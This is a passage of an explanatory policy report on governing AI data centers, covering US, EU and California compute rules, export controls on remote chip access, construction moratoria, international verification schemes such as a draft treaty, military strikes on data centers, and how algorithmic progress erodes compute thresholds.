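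Developers had a separate duty to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They had to describe planned and ongoing training, their security measures, who held the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10<sup>23</sup>, which 1,000 H100s could reach in about a day and a half. This lower threshold was an attempt to cover specialized models that the general threshold misses.

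The two duties didn't always apply together. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at 40% of its peak speed, would need 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A smaller cluster of 16,000 H100s could do the same in 90 days, and its developer would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

These duties only required reporting and didn't allow the government to stop a run. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finalized the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

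### The cloud customer rule

Biden's order also extended an older plan. In January 2021, Trump had directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers, because hackers were renting American servers. Three years later, the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published a draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report any transactions with those customers that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) explains.

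The proposal went further than the reporting duties in Biden's order because the Commerce Department could have blocked a customer's access or set conditions on it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*. The order also addressed resold computing capacity. A US provider would have had to cut off any foreign reseller that didn't report its own customers' large training runs.

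However, the order's provisional test for reporting had a gap. A training run counted only if it both used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and took place on a cluster that met the 10<sup>20</sup> definition. A foreign customer that rented 40,000 H100s would have stayed below the 10<sup>20</sup> limit, at least if speed was measured with 8-bit numbers and without sparsity. It could have passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 37 days without triggering a report.

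The AI law database AGORA listed the rule as proposed but not finalized in March 2025, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, and the rule doesn't appear to have advanced since. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That provision would serve little purpose if reporting were already compulsory.

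### The AI Diffusion Framework

The most detailed duties that any government has written for AI data centers were part of an export rule that the US never enforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued a week before Biden left office, required licenses to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with many exceptions. It cited the risk that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance. The rule addressed these safety concerns mainly by controlling which countries got the chips.

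The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the main limits. Eighteen close allies faced no restrictions. In other countries, except countries of concern such as China, buyers could place orders of up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs without a license. Buyers without trusted status could together receive up to 50,000 GPUs per country, or 100,000 if their government signed an agreement with the United States.

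A company could avoid the country cap by having its data centers approved in advance. The government had created this approval program in October 2024, and the new rule split it in two. Companies based in the United States or an allied country could seek "universal" status and put up to 7% of their AI compute in any one country outside that group. Companies from most other countries could seek "national" status and buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years.

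These caps alone wouldn't have kept the largest training runs in allied countries, which was one of the rule's aims. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 7% of that would have been 350,000, enough to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four days at 40% of peak speed. Even a country's basic cap of 50,000 would have allowed such a run in a month. The government therefore needed conditions on what approved data centers did with their chips.

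The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set those conditions. Among other things, an approved company had to:

- report the number and type of its advanced chips, facility by facility, every February and August;
- keep records for five years and let the government audit its records and buildings;
- get permission before training certain advanced models outside the allied group, or for a cloud customer based outside it;
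- have an accredited outside assessor certify its security every year, and have no windows in the rooms with the servers.

The training limit applied to models with unpublished parameters trained on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). It allowed running such a model for customers and fine-tuning it (training the finished model further) with up to a quarter of the original compute. For a model like Grok 4, that quarter would be 1.25 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the permitted fine-tuning could have used more compute than a training run that needed permission.

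Another condition, meant to prevent theft, required a company to set a maximum output rate for every connection through which someone could reach a model's parameters. If someone could copy the parameters out within six months at that rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. For a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. A leading model writes a thousand words, or roughly 6 kilobytes, in ten seconds, so a service with about a hundred simultaneous users would have needed such an interface.

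Companies were supposed to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) reports. The text stayed in the federal code until November 2026, when the government formally removed most of it, including the legal category of advanced models on which the training limit depended. Even if parts of the guidelines for data centers survive, that limit no longer applies to anything.

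### From shipping chips to renting them

US export law long treated renting a chip differently from shipping one. The Bureau of Industry and Security held in a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud wasn't an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy certain chips could therefore rent them in a third country, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

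The first change in 2026 attached conditions to chip sales. In January, the US government began case-by-case review of exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify that the receiving site will screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. The exporter must also list remote users connected to China, Russia and six other places. The rule doesn't limit the size of the models the site may train.

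The second, broader change took effect on November 19, 2026. A company now needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide significant compute to companies based in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for significant compute at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or roughly one of Nvidia's newest racks.

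Suppose a data center operator in Japan wants to rent 1,000 H100s to the subsidiary of a Chinese company. A seller who knows of this plan needs a license before shipping the chips. If the operator bought them for Japanese customers and later decides to rent them to the subsidiary, that change of use also requires a license. The threshold applies to linked data centers together, so placing 500 chips at each of two sites doesn't avoid the rule if the sites are linked to share work. Executive Order 14110 had counted only machines in a single data center.

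The threshold is also about 66 times lower than the order's. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the rule covers far more than the training of leading models. Compliance is hard to check from outside because 760 H100s need only about 1.1 MW of IT power, too little to find reliably by satellite, so enforcement will depend mostly on sales and customer records.

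Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The government is accepting comments until January 19, so the details may change. Morrison Foerster says some of the government's statements about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable.

The rule's stated purpose is national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says it should prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to evade existing export restrictions. The rule may reduce the risk that a foreign military misuses an advanced model. But it requires no safety tests, and an American developer can train a model of any size without being subject to it.

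Congress has considered putting similar controls into statute, which a later administration couldn't reverse as easily as a regulation. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend the Export Control Reform Act to remote use of controlled chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have location verification, and would mainly bind exporters. Neither appears to have become law, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends on January 3, 2027.

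### Safety laws that bind developers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in less than two and a half hours. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act calls the developer a "provider", meaning the company that offers the model, not the one that rents out the chips.

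One of these duties extends to the data center, because Article 55 requires the developer to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model's physical infrastructure as well as for the model itself. Anthropic doesn't run the buildings that Amazon supplies, so it would have to obtain that protection through its contract. If the protection failed, the Commission would hold Anthropic responsible, not Amazon. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since August 2026.

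California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning, to report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have put duties directly on data centers. It applied to anyone operating a cluster that met nearly the same definition as the one in Biden's order. Before a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's work promptly. Unlike the federal cloud rule, the bill would have covered American customers too. Governor Gavin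 Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and SB 53 left these duties out.

Lawmakers keep using compute thresholds despite criticism. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the main reason is that thresholds are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

Safety bills in Congress have mostly targeted developers too. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing program. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026 would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, as Reason (November 2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. A ban on development would take some work away from data centers, which is different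 from requiring their operators to check that work.

Recent proposals elsewhere have purposes other than AI safety. The European Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act, announced in 2025, is primarily industrial policy, part of an effort to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some for computing clusters, according to AsiaOne (October 2026) in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. They would restrict transferring these technologies and deploying certain models abroad, but not foreigners' access to Chinese models through websites or apps. A Chinese data center could therefore keep serving foreign users this way.

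### Stopping construction

A moratorium stops companies from building new data centers but puts no duty on those already working. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national one in 2026, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt construction until Congress adopted safeguards for AI. The bill's supporters worry about jobs, electricity prices and the environment as well as dangerous AI. It hasn't become law.

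Local opposition has had more success. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. These objections apply to a large data center whatever it computes, so the votes are weak evidence about support for AI safety rules.

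A national moratorium on new data centers would be easy to check, which is a large practical advantage in a safety measure. Free satellite images show land clearing, and inspectors wouldn't have to tell training from inference or see anyone's code. A moratorium could also gain a lot of time, because the largest site's compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and a year without new buildings could prevent much of that growth. Companies that wanted to build again would also have a strong reason to accept safety legislation.

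But existing sites could continue training, and their owners could replace the chips without building anything. With Nvidia's newest racks, Colossus 2 could run about three times its present compute on its current IT power. To prevent this, a moratorium would have to cover new hardware as well as new buildings, which would make it much harder to check with overhead imagery.

Developers might also build elsewhere. A town's ban can move a project to the next county, and a national ban could move it to a country where American regulators have less influence. Companies that already have large sites would gain an advantage over those that don't. And because a moratorium treats all builders alike, a careful developer would get no more compute than a reckless one. A moratorium makes most sense as a temporary step while a government prepares rules that can distinguish between the two, provided that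 it also limits chip upgrades and that other countries cooperate. Scattered local bans don't limit chip upgrades or secure other countries' cooperation.

### Legal limits

*Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) argues that controlling AI through compute may be necessary but won't be easy. One difficulty in the United States is that no statute gives an agency general authority over AI data centers. Presidents have therefore relied on older laws, which explains some of the resulting rules' odd limits.

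The 1950 Defense Production Act lets the government collect information about industries that matter for national defense. Biden used it to demand reports, but it would have been a weak basis for requiring permission to train a model. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to transactions with a foreign interest, so a cloud rule based on it could cover foreign customers but not purely American ones. The Export Control Reform Act requires some connection to an export or transfer, which is why the November rule formally regulates the movement and use of chips rather than cloud services themselves.

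Export rules are also quick to issue. According to the January 2026 rule, the Act exempts them from the usual requirements for public comment and a delay before taking effect. But a new administration can withdraw them just as quickly, as one did with the Diffusion Framework within four months. A compute provider has little reason to build an expensive compliance system for a rule that may be withdrawn by its first deadline. Legislation would be more stable and could cover domestic customers.

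Even Congress would face constitutional limits. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show guest records to police on demand, because it gave owners no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. A law giving inspectors immediate access to cloud customers' records would be open to the same challenge. Courts allow exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing, but it isn't clear whether they would include data centers. A duty to report only customers above a threshold, with a right to contest further demands, would be legally safer.

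Privacy law also restricts voluntary reporting. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that offer computing or storage to the public from giving customers' records to the government unless there is legal process, the customer consents or another exception applies. This may help explain why the Cloud Security Act would explicitly permit providers to report.

The Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property, so landowners could challenge a moratorium on data centers as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to development around Lake Tahoe wasn't automatically a taking. A temporary moratorium on data centers would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving. A permanent ban could give landowners a stronger claim if their land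 had no other valuable use.

Rules that reach across borders can conflict with foreign law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that checks on customers must be reconciled with European data protection law, which restricts sending personal data to the United States. Other governments also object that compute controls protect American dominance. US partners protested the Diffusion Framework, although it would have let most of them buy tens of thousands of chips, and the Trump administration later dropped it. Countries with few or no AI data centers have the least say because they lack comparable sites on which to set their own conditions.

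## Could states verify an AI agreement at data centers?

A national law applies only to data centers that the government has some legal power over, and developers can move work abroad. An international agreement could cover more sites. But few governments would limit their own AI companies unless they could check that rival countries were doing the same, and most proposals for such checks rely on data centers.

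### Where the sites are

The United States hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy in *The Compute Coalition* (2026). Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers appear to have less combined computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle campus. China's share is less clear, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If most of that is in China, an agreement between the United States and China would cover about 80% of the total.

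These shares could change while governments negotiate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped the AI chips that six large American and Chinese cloud companies publicly rented out at each of their locations in October 2023. They divided countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries have chips suitable for training, "Compute South" countries have chips more useful for running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries have no AI chips in the public cloud. Only 30 countries had any GPUs to rent, and in 13 of them the best one was the V100, which dates from 2017.

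The census leaves out Google's TPUs and companies' private clusters. It also doesn't count chips, so even a "North" country may be unable to train a leading model. The census is becoming outdated too. It found no GPUs in the UAE, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues now rank first among ten countries for returns on new AI data centers, in a ranking that excludes the risk of war.

### Whose law applies

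A country has *territorial jurisdiction* over what happens within its borders. The UAE can send inspectors into an Amazon data center in the country or order the local utility to cut the power. The United States can't do either without the UAE's consent. But Amazon is an American company, so the US government has jurisdiction over it by nationality and can order it to hand over records or stop serving a customer. If the two governments give Amazon conflicting orders, the outcome depends on which government has more power to enforce its order.

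Jurisdiction over companies by nationality covers a lot of compute abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value of all the projects. Among projects said to involve AI, American companies operated 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value, though this is probably an underestimate. These shares are approximate because projects worth 36% of the total had no identified operator and the data end in 2024.

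When a data center is in a country outside the agreement, reports would be easier to get than visits. If the United States joined and the UAE didn't, Washington could require Amazon to report on its Emirati sites, but foreign inspectors would still need the UAE's permission to enter them.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that a verifier must check:

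- The developer described each declared job accurately.
- Each declared job followed the rules, for example by staying below a compute limit.
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
- The country has no large clusters that it didn't declare.

A government that wanted to cheat would do so where it was least likely to get caught, so the system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Perfect records from every declared site would be of little use if a country could hide another site of the same size.

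Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Checking smaller jobs would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computing.

### From counting chips to rerunning a training job

The main early proposal is Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* He compares AI chips to centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for power plants or for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries use them peacefully. Shavit's equivalent for AI combines a record of who owns each chip, snapshots that the chips save as they work, and a detailed record of each training run.

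**Chip accounting** comes first, because inspectors can't check chips they don't know about. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so monitors could follow new ones from production to installation. Existing chips are harder to trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that smugglers have probably already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a very large training run.

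Under **registration**, owners would declare where their clusters were and what chips they contained. The verifier could then compare these declarations with chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find omissions, at least for large sites.

**Inspection** would confirm that the chips were where their owners said. Inspectors could visit the site, or the owner could keep foreigners out of the building by sending selected servers to a neutral place. In Shavit's plan, inspectors would check a random sample of chips for the right serial numbers, stored snapshots and signs of tampering. They would need to find only one chip used in a prohibited run. If one in every 1,000 chips had been used this way, a random sample of 2,300 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them.

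Shavit estimated that catching training runs of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

The number of inspections rises with the world's total compute and falls with the size of the training run. The table applies Shavit's formula to 43 million H100-equivalents, roughly the number that may be operating now.

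| Size of run to catch (FLOP) | Chip inspections per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 33,000 | 33 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 330,000 | 330 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 million | 3,300 |

A limit near the size of the leading models would therefore need only a small agency to verify it, while a much lower limit would need one far larger than the IAEA's inspectorate. All these figures assume that the chips save trustworthy snapshots, which would require installing new firmware and replacing some older chips.

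**Monitoring at the site** would continue between visits, using cameras, power meters and devices that record traffic between chips. Inspectors could also limit what the hardware can do. For example, slow cables between chips would hamper most training but still allow inference. Methods like DiLoCo would weaken this limit.

**Recomputing samples** of a declared training run would test whether the developer's account of it was accurate. The developer would keep the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. A verifier would pick a stretch between two saved copies, rerun it and compare the result with the later copy. Recomputing even 1% of a run the size of Grok 4's would take 1,000 H100s about 73 days, so the verifier would probably check much less. If 5% of the record were false, a check of 100 random stretches would still include at least one false stretch more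 than 99% of the time.

The verifier might not recognize the false stretch. Two honest runs can differ slightly because of the hardware, and researchers still need tests that can detect records designed to look genuine. The developer would also want to keep its model and data secret. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the check on a cluster that both sides have secured, which would release little more than a pass or fail result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic, using security features built into chips, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions of these features could withstand a determined attacker.

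**Whistleblowers** could report sites or training runs that technical checks had missed. A large secret project would need builders, technicians and AI researchers, any of whom might object to it. Whistleblower programs could start without new technology, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were to the violator.

Baker and colleagues group these and other methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle check all four claims by itself.

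| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of their own work | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate a site's total work, and reruns test the declared jobs | Important technical problems remain unsolved |
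| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Staff may be few or loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what staff say | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each government investigates the others | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

If three layers each missed a violation half the time, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only one time in eight. In practice the failures could be related, since a secret site with a small, loyal staff would weaken both whistleblower programs and interviews. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until research has progressed substantially.

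### A draft treaty to stop training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a possible treaty to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until they can do so safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and a technical body would manage the compliance checks.

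The main limits are:

- **Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents:** Governments must register them within 120 days and place them in monitored facilities.
- **Training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP:** Developers need approval in advance and must accept monitoring.
- **Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP:** The treaty bans them, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
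- **Further training of existing models:** The limit is 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

These limits are very low by current standards. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, or 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that level by mid-2025. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 that year, and a cluster of just five GPUs from Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks would exceed the cluster limit.

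Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned amount. The table shows their estimates for clusters of different sizes, assuming 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | When authorities should have found all such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours | Day 1 |
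| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues consider sites with 10,000 chips fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. In their schedule, the search for the smallest clusters continues into the second year. This conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster.

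Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership and keep running existing models. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't establish what a cluster was being used for, the owner would have to switch it off. The treaty would also require monitoring of chip production and restrict research into better AI methods, because more efficient training would make a fixed compute limit less effective.

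### Cost, intrusion and consent

Colossus 2 would reach the banned amount in about 14 minutes. The ban would remove much of the reason for building sites like this, on which companies have spent tens of billions of dollars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would also give up useful AI capabilities and the US lead in AI, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. A government that thought the risk was much smaller would probably think the treaty gave up too much.

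The treaty would be intrusive even for modest projects. A developer planning a run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 1/50,000 of Grok 4's compute, would have to provide all its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so an American company would need a Chinese official's permission. The draft forbids inspectors from removing data. It also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military ones, but the other side may distrust those sites most.

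The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two on-site inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. The draft goes well beyond on-site inspection, since it also provides for tracking AI researchers and lets officials interview them. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse such powers, but they expect that an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more. That argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly likely, because governments would gain the surveillance powers even if it never arrived.

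The hardest problem is getting countries to consent to inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that on-site inspections give stronger assurance than remote methods but require countries to agree to them. Under the draft, a country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But a council that initially consists of the United States and China must unanimously approve these inspections, so either country could veto an inspection of its own site. The other could treat the veto as a sign of guilt, but it would have to rely on its own intelligence to find out more.

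A country could also leave the treaty with a year's notice. It would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, but it might refuse. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet. They also describe smaller steps, such as exchanging the locations and capacities of data centers and giving advance notice of the largest training runs. These steps are a more realistic start because they would mostly concern sites that are already hard to hide, and neither country would have to stop training.

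### Data centers as military targets

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft treaty would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Data centers have already been attacked in war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Iran was retaliating against Gulf states for US and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, according to GDN Online's *Amazon cloud units data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*.

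Amazon said the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that firefighting caused water damage, AP reported. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's cloud. It also cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Analysts quoted in Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) see a new kind of war as AI becomes strategically important.

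The strikes took two of the three groups of data centers in Amazon's UAE region offline. Cloud companies normally protect customers by spreading services over several sites, but this failed because the attacks damaged more than one at once (Christian 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). On April 30, Amazon said the UAE region was still "unable to reliably support customer applications" (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*). Iran's military has also publicly threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to 19 times its earlier price, or $5 million for $100 million of coverage.

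An attacker could use a treaty's register as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A register would add little danger for the largest sites, because Iran found Amazon's data centers without one. A register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would reveal many more places that outsiders can't easily find.

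Moving chips into fewer facilities would have a similar drawback, because an enemy could disable the chips more easily even if the government had kept to the treaty. This might make governments reluctant to consolidate. Scher and colleagues consider the same vulnerability an advantage, because other countries could use it if a government broke the treaty.

Scher and colleagues also expect data centers can probably be shut down without much collateral damage. The Gulf strikes are evidence against this, since they disrupted banking, business and consumer services across the region. Amazon's sites there provided general cloud services, so an attack on a campus used only for training might do less harm to the public. But many AI clusters both train models and serve users, and destroying one would stop both activities.

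## Does the data center still matter if progress depends less on large training runs?

Many of the safety rules that governments and researchers have proposed, from California's SB 53 to MIRI's draft treaty, depend on the number of operations in a single training run. That number may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent gains in ability, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

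Kaplan also thinks a developer could keep up with the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in one run, even if it put no limits on its own research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article. If he is right, a rule that starts at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP might eventually cover no leading model.

"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Still, Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against the claim that a training threshold identifies the most dangerous models, but much weaker evidence against the claim that whoever leads in AI needs large data centers.

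### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, reaching a given level of ability takes a sixth as much compute after one year and 1/216 as much after three. A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP three years from now would be about as capable as one trained with 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP today, which is 40 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

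The table shows how the compute needed for a given model changes over time, starting from 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. The chip counts assume H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. The slower rate comes from a smaller study.

| Years from now | FLOP, at 6 times a year | H100s | FLOP, at 1.9 times a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 16,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 16,000 |
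| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,700 | 5.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 8,600 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 450 | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 75 | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,400 |

At the faster rate, the developer would need only 75 H100s after three years. The chips would draw about 110 kilowatts, little enough power for them to run in a shipping container. Covenant-72B, which strangers trained together over the internet, took slightly more compute than the developer would then need.

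Patel and Han (2026) estimated the slower rate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using each year's published methods and public training data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This estimate is probably too low for leading developers, because the experiments went up to only 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and left out secret methods and reinforcement learning.

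Scale may explain part of the gap between the two rates. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a method saves about 10% at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but makes training four times more efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. If that pattern is common, someone with 75 H100s wouldn't get the full benefit of methods that leading developers found on much larger clusters, and the sixfold rate exaggerates how fast small projects can catch up.

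But large savings are possible at modest scale. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. The compute saving was 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on math. These figures compare how well the models predict text before any reinforcement learning, so they don't show that Magic could build an equally capable finished product for that price.

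The pace may also have changed since Ho and colleagues made their estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In those figures, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Some of that may come from larger training runs, so the speedup isn't a direct measure of efficiency gains.

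### What the size of a training run leaves out

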